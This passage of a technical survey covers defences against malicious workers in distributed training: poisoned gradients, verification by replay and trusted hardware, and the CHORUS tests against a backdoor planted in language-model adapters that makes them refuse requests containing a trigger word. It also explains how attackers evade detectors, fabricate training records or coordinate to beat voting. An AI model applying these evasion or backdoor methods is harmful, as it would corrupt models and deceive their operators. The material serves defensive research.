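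With ordinary gradient descent and plain averaging, three of four training runs diverged when just 1% of each batch consisted of images that imitated the small-shift attack. All of these images were valid and had valid labels. With Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, the harmful gradients themselves reduced accuracy to about 10%, the same as guessing, but the images could not reduce it that far. Poisoning 20% of each batch lowered the best validation accuracy from 67.1% to between 61.2% and 62.5%, depending on the attack, and training took at least four times as long to reach its best accuracy.

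The match also got worse as the images had to look more normal. Bouaziz and colleagues let the attacker submit any numbers at all, any valid image, or only images very close to real ones, and each tighter rule weakened the attack. The attacker in these experiments knew the model's current parameters and could submit new images at every step, which they call impractical for now. The premise therefore holds only approximately for neural networks, and it holds less well the more the operator knows about what honest data looks like.

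At best, an endpoint-side check could reject every message that no honest worker could send. An attacker would then have to behave like an honest worker with bad data, but could still do any harm that data poisoning can do. No endpoint-side check can reduce the harm further, because, as *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) explains, a worker can turn any poisoned dataset into a gradient attack by computing gradients on it.

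Recomputing the work wouldn't expose this attacker either. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that participants who poison their data can hand over the whole dataset and prove they did every calculation correctly. On tasks with no clear right answer, such as moderating online comments, they can also claim that the data reflects their honest opinion, and rejecting it as an outlier might silence a real minority. They can't make that claim when the operator assigns the data, as in Covenant-72B, because a worker then has no legitimate reason to use anything else.

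### What a signature proves

Encryption prevents outsiders from reading a message. A digital signature lets the receiver confirm who sent it and that nobody changed it on the way. Training over the internet needs both, but neither shows whether the sender did its work properly. A worker that should send 12 can sign and encrypt −12, and the message will arrive intact.

Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that safe training probably requires signed data from known sources, but that even this data shouldn't be fully trusted. A real, identifiable person may still submit false data to promote a product or an opinion.

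Signatures are more useful after something has gone wrong, because they stop workers from denying what they sent. In the scheme by Lu and colleagues, stage A might send 4 to stage B and −4 to stage C, making B look guilty. If A has to sign each message along with the training step number, the two signed messages prove that A lied, but not which value was correct.

### Who caused the error?

A detector may correctly find that something is wrong but blame the wrong worker. Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that an error from an early pipeline stage may grow as it passes through the pipeline and cross a threshold only several stages later.

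Suppose the verifiers flag errors larger than 1, and each honest stage makes an incoming error 50% larger. An attacker in stage 2 introduces an error of 0.6. It grows to 0.9 after stage 3 and 1.35 after stage 4, so the first worker flagged is an honest one in stage 4. SENTINEL would then mark the batch as tainted, which protects workers in stage 5 and later, but not the worker in stage 4, because no earlier verifier flagged the error.

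If batches always follow the same route, the same honest worker will accumulate the violations and be banned after five. Random routing, as in SWARM, spreads the violations over several workers, which makes a wrongful ban less likely but leaves the attacker just as hard to find.

Harm can also spread through honest workers when they average their models. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied 16 workers that fine-tuned a language model together without a central server. Each worker trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a fixed model. In each round, it exchanged adapters with three neighbours and averaged them with its own. One attacker planted a backdoor that made the model refuse any request containing a trigger word.

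The honest workers never trained on a poisoned example, but they picked up the backdoor through averaging and passed it on. The backdoor had little visible effect in the first 12 rounds. By round 24, the worst-affected honest worker refused up to 78% of requests with the trigger, compared with about 5% when there was no attacker. A neighbour that tested this worker's adapter would be right to reject it, but the failed test would not mean that the worker was malicious.

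### When the receiver sees only a sum

Many federated systems hide individual clients' updates from the server. Wang and Li explain that a server can sometimes reconstruct a client's private images or text from that client's update. Secure aggregation prevents this by combining the updates cryptographically, so the server learns only their total.

One way to do this is for pairs of clients to agree on secret random numbers, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have updates of 1, 2 and −58. The first two share the number 40, and the last two share 15. They send:

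- 1 + 40 = 41
- 2 − 40 + 15 = −23
- −58 − 15 = −73

The random numbers cancel in the total, leaving the correct −55. But the server never sees the suspicious −58 and can't use the three numbers it receives to work out which client sent it. It also can't calculate a median, a Krum score or the cosine between two clients' updates.

The server can still test the total, for example by measuring whether it makes the model worse. If the total fails, the server can throw away the round but does not know which client to exclude from the next one. Adding up updates in smaller groups would narrow the search but give each client less privacy. Detection conflicts with privacy because a detector needs the same access to individual updates that a dishonest server would use to spy on clients.

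### Cheap checks that catch crude attacks

Despite these limits, the case for endpoint-side checks is strong. They can run without access to anyone's private data and stop a bad message before it affects the model. In SENTINEL's tests, the attacks that would have destroyed training were among the easiest to catch. Forcing attackers to give up those attacks is a large gain, even if subtler ones remain.

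Wang and Li propose a check of this kind that takes less than a second. It protects clients from a malicious server that alters the model to make their updates reveal more. Before real training begins, the client trains the received model for five steps on 128 of its own examples. It tracks the mean, the spread and the largest value in the layers that attackers usually alter, and refuses to take part if any of them changes abnormally.

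In one test, a known attack produced anomaly scores of nearly 100 billion, while the scores for an unaltered model stayed below 4,000 throughout training. Such a large gap is possible because ordinary training would almost never produce the altered model, so the premise about an honest sender fails.

Wang and Li go further and claim that these attacks can't be both effective and hard to detect. The best counterexample is SEER, an attack whose altered models pass the usual inspections of parameters and gradients. Wang and Li respond that SEER needs batch normalisation, which many modern models no longer use, and that it stops working well when clients train for several steps before sending back an update. These are good reasons not to worry much about SEER in a modern system, but they don't prove that nobody will find an attack without these weaknesses.

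### Testing behaviour instead of statistics

A receiver that gets a whole model or adapter can run it and observe its behaviour, as well as measure its weights. Biswas and colleagues built a defence called CHORUS on this idea, using two tests for the refusal backdoor.

For the first test, the receiver picks a random word and writes a prompt with an example request containing that word, followed by a refusal. It then asks a new question containing the same word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal much more readily than a clean adapter does, even though the receiver's word isn't the attacker's trigger. Each receiver tries 30 prompts and counts the refusals. The receivers reject the adapter if a majority of them get refusals in more than 25% of the answers.

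The second test looks for a refusal that the adapter has memorised. The receivers collect sentences that the adapter tends to produce, then measure how much more likely each sentence becomes when the prompt includes it as an example. The gain is large for an unfamiliar sentence and close to zero for a memorised one, which was already likely. The receiver compares the gain for the sender's adapter with the gain for its own:

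r = (gain for the sender's adapter) / (gain for the receiver's adapter)

In one case, the attacker's refusal had a gain of −0.08 in its own adapter and 1.07 in the receiver's, so r was −0.07. CHORUS rejects an adapter if r is below 0.1 for any sentence. In the runs that Biswas and colleagues measured, r never exceeded 0.024 for attackers' refusals and never fell below 0.110 for honest adapters. They chose the threshold to fit this gap, so the margin may differ for other models or attacks.

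The evaluation of CHORUS used two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and two instruction datasets. Without a defence, the attacker's neighbours refused between 48% and 63% of requests containing the trigger. With CHORUS, the average refusal rate was at most 2.2%. No honest worker exceeded 10% in any round, the same maximum as when the workers knew who the attacker was. Since each measurement used only 20 requests, 10% means two refusals, and clean models sometimes refuse too. Each test alone missed some of the attacker's adapters, but the tests together caught them all.

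### Why AlignIns rejected a third of honest updates

The best evidence for testing behaviour is the comparison with AlignIns, an earlier detector by Jiahao Xu and colleagues. AlignIns compares the directions and signs of updates. In these experiments, AlignIns rejected 34% to 37% of honest adapters and still missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. CHORUS rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters.

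The main reason is the threshold in AlignIns, which rejects any update more than one standard deviation from the median. The value furthest from the median is always at least that far away, so the rule rejects at least one update in almost every round. Suppose the honest adapters from three neighbours score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.53. The standard deviation is about 0.012 and the last score is 0.02 from the median, so AlignIns rejects that adapter, a third of the total, although the three are nearly identical.

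The comparison is a little unfair to AlignIns, which Xu and colleagues designed for a server that receives every client's update. But Biswas and colleagues also calculated its first-round false positive rate for larger groups, and it was still 47.6% when AlignIns compared all 16 updates. They used the default threshold, and a higher one would reject fewer updates.

### How much CHORUS can establish

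Biswas and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the words honest workers used in their probes and trained its adapter to answer such prompts normally. At first this hardly helped, and the receivers excluded the attacker in round 5. When the receivers tested it again in round 15, its refusal rates were 6.7%, 16.7% and 0%, all below the 25% threshold, so the probes alone would have let it back in, but the test for memorised refusals still rejected it. Its neighbours ended with an average refusal rate of 2.2%, compared with 61.7% without CHORUS.

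This is a better test than one with a fixed attack, and it supports using two different checks together. But it was a single run, and the paper doesn't report an attacker who trained against both checks.

The argument about honest workers with different data still applies to CHORUS. If a hospital's honest training data taught its model to decline every question about a certain drug, its adapter might fail the same tests as the attacker's. CHORUS can establish that an adapter has a behaviour the receivers don't want, which is often enough reason to reject it, but not that the sender cheated. The receivers also have to know which behaviour to test for. CHORUS tests for refusals, and a backdoor that inserted false information or faulty code would need other tests.

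Voting also requires most of each worker's neighbours to be honest. With three neighbours, at most one can be an attacker. The experiments with two and three attackers spread them out so that this condition held.

Behavioural tests can also be slow. CHORUS adds only about 400 bytes to each 80-megabyte adapter, but running the prompts made each round take between 3.0 and 4.1 times as long. In about the same time, a worker could do its own training and repeat that of all three neighbours, but it would need their private data, and these systems exist because the participants can't share it.

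## What recomputing the work adds, and the tolerance it still needs

Recomputing a worker's result can expose a false message that looks normal. In the earlier two-stage pipeline, the second stage couldn't detect that an activation of 9 was wrong. A checker that has the original input, 2, can repeat the first stage's multiplication by 3, get 6, and reject the 9.

Re-execution means recomputing some of a worker's steps from the same inputs and comparing the results. This checks the worker's message against the correct result for those inputs, rather than against a typical message as a statistical detector does. An honest worker with unusual data no longer looks suspicious, because the checker uses the same data.

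Re-execution also helps find the culprit when a detector blames an honest worker in stage 4 for an error that began in stage 2, as in the earlier example. If the checker repeats stage 4's work from the input that stage 4 received, it gets the same output that stage 4 sent, which clears that worker. Repeating stage 2's work exposes the attacker. This requires reliable records of what each worker received, such as messages signed by their senders.

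### Commit, draw, replay, compare

Recomputing everything at least doubles the work, as in Lu and colleagues' proposal to give each pipeline stage a copy of the previous stage's layers. Checking a random sample takes less computation. Hengrui Jia and colleagues applied this idea to training in 2021, in a method called Proof-of-Learning. The trainer regularly saves the model's state as a checkpoint and records which data it used between checkpoints. A verifier then repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and compares the resulting model states with the saved ones.

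The original version didn't hold up. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, cite later work showing that an attacker could produce records that pass the check for less than the cost of honest training. Newer methods keep the basic idea but are stricter about the order of events:

1. The worker commits to its inputs, starting state and result by publishing a hash of them. A hash is a short code computed from data, and finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible, so the worker can't change its records later.
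2. The verifier randomly draws some of the recorded segments.
3. The worker hands over the records for those segments, and the verifier replays them.
4. The verifier compares each result with the one in the record.

SciCheck measures the difference relative to how far the parameters moved. If a segment starts at parameters w, the worker claims to have reached w′, and the replay reaches ŵ, the error is

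e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

Suppose a model's only parameter starts at 2.00, the worker claims it ended at 2.50, and the replay ends at 2.51. The error is 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02. If the worker instead does nothing and reports 2.00 as both the start and the end, the error is 0.51/0.51 = 1.

### Statistics and replay on the same runs

Nguyen and colleagues designed SciCheck for one scientist who trains a model and another who verifies the run afterwards. No work passes between machines during training in this setting, but the experiments are useful here because they apply a statistical detector and a replay check to the same runs.

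The verifier can check a few training steps by repeating them from the same starting state on the same data, which gives the same result apart from rounding. It can't check a whole run by training the model again and comparing the final parameters, because two honest runs with different random starting values end up with different parameters.

For the statistical part, the verifier trains a reference model and records 15 or 16 statistics at each step, including the loss and the gradient's length and skewness. An Anomaly Transformer, a type of neural network, learns what normal sequences of these statistics look like. Two simpler checks flag an unusually weak "effective signal", explained below, and statistics that repeat those from the previous epoch (one pass through the data). For the replay part, the verifier draws ten segments of 50 steps each.

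The tests used three kinds of model with about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. One classified particle-physics data, one distinguished cats from dogs, and an autoencoder compressed and reconstructed images of handwritten digits. The malicious scientist flipped some of the gradient signs at every step, corrupted some of the training data, or skipped the end of training and invented the records for it. Each attack affected 10%, 30% or 50% of the signs, data or steps. The main experiment had 1,620 runs.

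The table gives F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated over whole runs. A perfect detector scores 1. Each test used five malicious runs and 15 honest ones, so a detector that rejected every run would score 0.40.

| Model | Full system | Honest runs rejected by full system | Replay alone | Statistics alone, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle data | 0.966 | 0% | 0.966 | 0.558 |
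| Cats and dogs | 0.906 | 4.4% | 0.922 | 0.433 |
| Autoencoder | 0.976 | 0% | 0.976 | 0.609 |

Replay provided nearly all of the benefit. It caught every run with flipped signs or corrupted data, because these attacks affected every segment. Adding the statistics made the full system slightly worse than replay alone on the cats-and-dogs model, because it rejected more honest runs. The only attacks that got through were invented records. The full system accepted 31% to 47% of the runs with 10% of their steps missing, 2% to 4% of those with 30% missing, and none with half missing.

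### Why flipping signs weakens the signal

The effective signal measures how far a gradient's entries lean towards one sign. If ḡ is the mean of the entries and q is the mean of their squares, then

η = ḡ² / q

This is 1 if all entries are equal and close to 0 if the positive and negative entries cancel.

Suppose an attacker flips each entry's sign with probability s. The squares don't change, so q stays the same. An entry g keeps its value with probability 1 − s and becomes −g with probability s, so its expected value is

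(1 − s) · g − s · g = (1 − 2s) · g

The mean therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2s, and since η depends on the square of the mean,

η′ ≈ (1 − 2s)² · η

For example, suppose 70% of a million entries are 1 and the rest are −1. The mean is 0.4 and η is 0.16. If the attacker flips the signs of a random 10%, 66% are 1, the mean is 0.32, and η is about 0.10, which is 64% of its original value. Flipping 30% reduces η to 16% of its original value, and flipping half reduces it almost to zero.

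SciCheck rejects a run whose average effective signal is below 40% of the verifier's. By the formula, this catches attackers who flip more than 14% to 18% of the signs, depending on the model. This is consistent with the experiments, in which the check caught every run with 30% or 50% of the signs flipped. With 10% flipped, it caught 29% of the cats-and-dogs runs and none of the others.

The formula also reveals a blind spot outside the range that Nguyen and colleagues tested. If s is 1, then (1 − 2s)² is also 1, so reversing the whole gradient leaves the effective signal unchanged, although the model now moves in the wrong direction. The loss would probably expose the attack, and a replay would catch it without a statistic designed to detect reversals.

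### Invented records that look normal

The scientists who skipped part of the training filled the gap with slightly noisy copies of the statistics from the last epoch they actually ran. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the Anomaly Transformer or two standard anomaly detectors, an Isolation Forest and a One-Class SVM, could tell these runs from honest ones. A randomly chosen fabricated run scored as more anomalous than a randomly chosen honest run at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so no threshold could separate the two groups.

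The Anomaly Transformer ranked runs with corrupted data as more anomalous than honest runs 98% of the time for the particle-data model and 100% of the time for the autoencoder. But it failed on the fabricated runs because their statistics came from honest training.

The attacker's task was easier here than in most distributed training, because SciCheck's scientists report their own statistics. A gradient detector computes statistics from the messages it receives, so a worker has to send whole messages that look normal. The result applies most directly to paid workers who want credit for work they haven't done, since they don't need to cause any particular damage.

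### How many segments to check

In SciCheck's tests, a segment that the scientist had skipped entirely always had an error of 1, above the highest tolerance of 0.84. It therefore failed whenever the verifier drew it. If a share s of the segments is fabricated, each random draw misses them with probability 1 − s. The chance that k draws all miss is at most (1 − s)ᵏ, so the probability of detection is at least

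1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Here s is the share of segments, not the share of signs as in the previous formula. If a tenth of the segments in each run are fabricated, at most 35% of runs should pass a check with ten draws. The measured share was 31% to 49%, depending on the model.

The highest figure came from the cats-and-dogs model, where 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed. In 21 of these, the verifier's draws missed the fabricated part, which happened more often than expected. In the other, the verifier drew a segment in which the scientist had computed 35 of the 50 steps. The segment's error was 0.58, below that test's tolerance of 0.65.

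The next table shows how many checks an operator needs.

| Share of segments fabricated | Checks for 90% detection | Checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

These numbers hardly depend on the length of the run. If a tenth of the segments are fabricated, twenty-two checks are enough whether the run has 1,000 segments or a million. Replay therefore needs few checks to catch attackers who have to cheat often, as most workers who want to save effort do.

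Recomputing k segments is much less efficient against an attacker who needs only a few bad steps, such as one planting a backdoor. If only one segment is false, the chance of catching it is k divided by the total number of segments, or between 1.5% and 12% in SciCheck's runs. In a distributed run, the operator also has to check each worker, and needs 22 checks per worker for a 90% chance of catching any one worker that fakes a tenth of its work. That comes to 2,816 checks for a run with 128 workers.

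### Why the draws must stay hidden

A worker who knew in advance which segments the verifier would check could do those honestly and fake the rest. The verifier therefore has to draw the segments after the worker's commitment, using something the worker can't predict. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using the next block that appears on a public blockchain.

Their design commits the records one epoch at a time, so the scientist doesn't have to store every checkpoint until the end. This reduces storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the verifier announces the draws after each epoch and makes exactly ten in total, a scientist who has seen all ten knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues propose deciding separately for each segment whether to check it, with the same probability every time, so that past draws provide no information about future ones.

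The records also have to form one continuous run. Otherwise a scientist could commit to an honest run and submit a different model. The verifier can prevent this by checking that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends at the submitted model, but SciCheck doesn't yet require this check. The experiments didn't include a working ledger or attackers who tried to pass the replay. They support the sampling formula but don't show how SciCheck would perform against an informed attacker.

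### Giving the same task to several workers

Instead of replaying work itself, an operator can give the same task to several workers and compare their answers. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) describes such methods for data parallelism, with a trusted server that holds all the data and hands out the tasks. DRACO, an earlier method, always recovers the correct gradient despite q Byzantine workers, but it has to give each task to at least 2q + 1 workers, and no method can guarantee recovery with fewer. With three attackers, this takes seven times as much computing.

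Konstantinidis and colleagues propose Aspis, a method that needs less computation. With seven workers and three copies of each task, the server divides a batch into 35 parts, one for each possible group of three workers, so every pair of workers shares five parts. The server treats two workers as agreeing only if their answers match on all five, then looks for the largest group in which everyone agrees.

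If three attackers each send their own false answers, the four honest workers form the only group of four, and the server identifies all the attackers. But attackers who know the rule can coordinate. Suppose workers 1, 2 and 3 are malicious, support the same false answers, and always agree with worker 7. Then workers 1, 2, 3 and 7 form one group of four, workers 4, 5, 6 and 7 form another, and the server can't tell which group is honest.

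Konstantinidis and colleagues prove that with r copies of each task, q attackers can corrupt at most

½ · C(2q, r)

parts, where C(2q, r) is the number of ways to choose r workers from 2q. In the example, this is 10 of the 35 parts, or 29%. With 15 workers and three attackers, it is 10 of 455, or 2.2%, compared with 20% if each part went to only one worker. When the server can't identify the attackers, it takes a majority vote on each part and then combines the parts using a median or a similar rule, which limits the remaining damage.

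Aspis therefore gives much stronger protection than comparing workers that were given different data, but it still relies on an honest majority, because no trusted machine repeats the work. It also assumes that honest workers return exactly the same numbers, which different kinds of graphics card often don't produce. It can't be used in federated learning, where the server doesn't have the data.

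### Replay on the trainer's own machine

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves most of the checking to the trainer. During training, a separate program records short fingerprints of the parameters, the optimiser's state and the data before and after each update. It then repeats about 1% of the updates on the same hardware and records the results. The records form a chain that a verifier can check later without repeating the training.

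The largest test trained a 2.02-billion-parameter model on two GPUs. Recording and replay increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Liu and Sharma also searched for harmful changes that a 100-million-parameter model's fingerprint wouldn't reveal, but the fingerprint revealed every altered model they report.

The program decides which updates to repeat by computing a random number from the committed record. An attacker might keep making small changes to the record until the number doesn't select the attacker's update. To prevent this, the program mixes in a secret that changes after each use, and the verifier registers each run in advance and rejects any run that the trainer abandons and restarts.

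This all depends on the recording program, which runs on a machine the attacker controls. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate it. They call this an engineering assumption. It is the weakest part of the design, since a trainer who could imitate the program could certify anything. They describe a version that replaces the assumption with a cryptographic proof, but it would be slower.

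### Trusted hardware

Hardware can protect the checking program more firmly. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor designed to keep even the machine's operating system from altering the program inside it. The processor can also prove to an outsider which program is running there. Many server processors have this feature, but few graphics processors do, and ordinary processors are too slow for training.

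*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combines a TEE with an untrusted graphics processor to verify differentially private training. This kind of training limits each example's gradient to a maximum length C and adds random noise, so that the model reveals little about any one person. The noise makes the model less accurate, which gives a company a reason to leave it out and claim to have added it.

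In their system, the graphics processor computes each gradient and sends it to the TEE, which holds the official copy of the model, adds the noise and updates the parameters. After each gradient arrives, the TEE secretly chooses whether to recompute it, with a 10% chance of doing so. An attacker who sends 50 false gradients has a 99.5% chance of being caught (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), while one who sends only five has a 41% chance.

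The TEE recomputes the selected gradients in the background while training continues, and certifies the model only if they all pass. This partly answers Dolatabadi and colleagues' objection that some attacks can ruin training before a random check happens. The check may still come too late to save the run, but the operator will know not to use the model.

With one GPU, the system increased training time by 4.4% to 14.9% on eight language-model tasks. When Ge and colleagues raised the checking rate to 15%, the TEE had trouble keeping up with the larger models, and the increase reached 30.2%.

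### Costs and trust

The next table compares these approaches. The measurements come from different models and machines, so they are only a rough guide.

| Approach | Cost | What the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating all the work | At least twice the computing | Whoever repeats it |
| DRACO, q attackers | 2q + 1 times the computing | The server, and that there are no more than q attackers |
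| Aspis with three copies | Three times the computing | The server and an honest majority |
| SciCheck | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of training the model again | The verifier, who needs the data, and the secrecy of the draws |
| Training Witnesses | Up to 1.19 times the training time | A program on the trainer's machine |
| TEE that checks 10% of steps | 1.04 to 1.15 times the training time | The processor's security |
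| Training entirely inside a TEE | 8 to 9.2 times the training time | The processor's security |

SciCheck uses a lot of computation because the verifier trains a full reference model, mainly for the statistical checks. Replaying the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds per run, and replay alone did as well as the full system or better. Most of the computation therefore went to the checks that helped least. The verifier would still need to do some honest training of its own to set the tolerance for the replay, but probably much less than a full reference model requires.

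Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets the trainer prove that it followed the agreed procedure without revealing its data. But Ge and colleagues estimate that existing proofs for private training can take more than 1,000 times the computing resources of ordinary training, even for a model with only 10 million parameters.

### The threshold returns

The same calculation can give different answers on different machines, which complicates all these methods. Computers round their results, and different machines may add the same numbers in a different order. A computer that keeps three significant digits might calculate 1,000 + 4 + 4 as 1,000, because it rounds away each 4 in turn. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Requiring exact agreement would therefore reject honest workers.

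The verifier has to allow some difference, called the numerical tolerance. Like a statistical detector's threshold, this tolerance sets a cutoff, but it can usually be much tighter because it only has to cover rounding, not the differences between workers' data. For language models, Ge and colleagues' system rejects any checked gradient that differs from the trusted result by more than about 1% of the maximum length C. By comparison, honest messages in the earlier gradient example differed from the mean by five times the mean gradient's length.

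The tolerance can be large, though. SciCheck sets it to at least ten times the largest error the verifier finds when it replays segments of its own reference run. For the cats-and-dogs model, this gave values from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, the verifier would accept a result wrong by 84% of the distance the parameters had moved. Graphics processor calculations for this type of model aren't exactly repeatable, and small differences can grow over 50 steps. Even with these tolerances, replay wrongly rejected about 3% of the honest runs.

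Replaying a single step on the same machine, as Training Witnesses does, largely avoids the problem, but an operator who has to check hundreds of volunteers' machines from outside can't do that. Ge and colleagues calibrate the tolerance for each combination of graphics processor and trusted processor, and have to recalibrate when the hardware changes. A volunteer run would need many calibrations or one looser tolerance for everyone.

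### A running account of tolerated error

Ge and colleagues show why one fixed tolerance works badly. In most steps, the results from the graphics processor and the TEE differ only slightly. In rare steps, the difference is about ten times as large, usually because an example's gradient is very close to the maximum length and a tiny rounding difference changes how much the system shortens it. A tolerance small enough for most steps would stop honest runs at the rare ones, but raising it to allow the rare steps would let an attacker add an error of that size at every step.

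Since even errors of rounding size can do damage, as Shi and colleagues found, the TEE keeps a running account of the differences it accepts. Whenever it checks a gradient, it calculates the difference from its own result as a fraction of C:

z = ‖gradient received − gradient recomputed‖ / C

If z is small, the TEE accepts the gradient but adds z to a total, and it stops the run if the total exceeds a fixed limit. If z is larger, it repeats the calculation at higher precision. It then either rejects the gradient or accepts it as a rare honest case, and it stops the run if there are too many of those. (For the image classifier, which had no rare large differences, the TEE skips the more precise calculation and uses a fixed cap.)

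Suppose a run has 10,000 steps, the TEE checks 10% of them, and the limit on the account's total is 0.5. Honest rounding gives a z of 0.0001 at each checked step, so an honest run adds about 0.1 to the account. If each step only had to pass a tolerance of 0.01, an attacker could add an error of 0.01 at every step and accumulate an error of 100 over the run. With the account, the total passes 0.5 after about 50 checks, or 500 steps, when the accumulated error is about 5. Smaller errors let the attacker continue for longer, but because the TEE checks a tenth of the steps, the accumulated error still can't go far above 5 without a good chance of detection.

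Ge and colleagues calculate how much error can pass within the tolerance over a whole run of the real system, in units of C. The limits are 5.48 and 9.50 for the language models RoBERTa and GPT-2, and 2.51 for the image classifier. An attacker has at most a 5% chance of exceeding them without being stopped. In their tests, one unit of error moved the model about as far as one completely false gradient of maximum length. The tolerance for RoBERTa was therefore equivalent to five or six such gradients in runs of more than 14,000 steps.

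Most statistical detectors lack this kind of limit, which applies to the attacker's total deviation over the whole run, whatever the pattern. But it limits only the size of the deviation, not the harm it causes. Ge and colleagues tested attackers who wanted a more accurate model with less privacy protection, and found that 50 false steps usually improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. They didn't test attackers who wanted to plant a backdoor, who might do more with the same number of steps.

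The account also never goes down, unlike a CUSUM total, so rounding differences in an honest run slowly add up toward the limit. A longer run therefore needs a higher limit, which also gives attackers more room. Ge and colleagues aimed to wrongly stop at most one run in 1,000. They could properly test this on only one new run, which stayed far within the limits.

### Correct work on bad data

Farhadkhani and colleagues' argument about poisoned data implies that no form of re-execution can show whether the inputs themselves are harmful. SciCheck caught every run with corrupted data because the verifier replayed the segments using the correct data. If the agreed dataset had already contained the false labels, the replay would have matched and the run would have passed.

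A record of the data is still useful if someone later discovers that the data was poisoned. The certificates in Training Witnesses let a verifier check whether a particular piece of text was in the training data. An operator would first have to recognise that a document contains a backdoor trigger, but could then use the certificates to find out which models trained on it.
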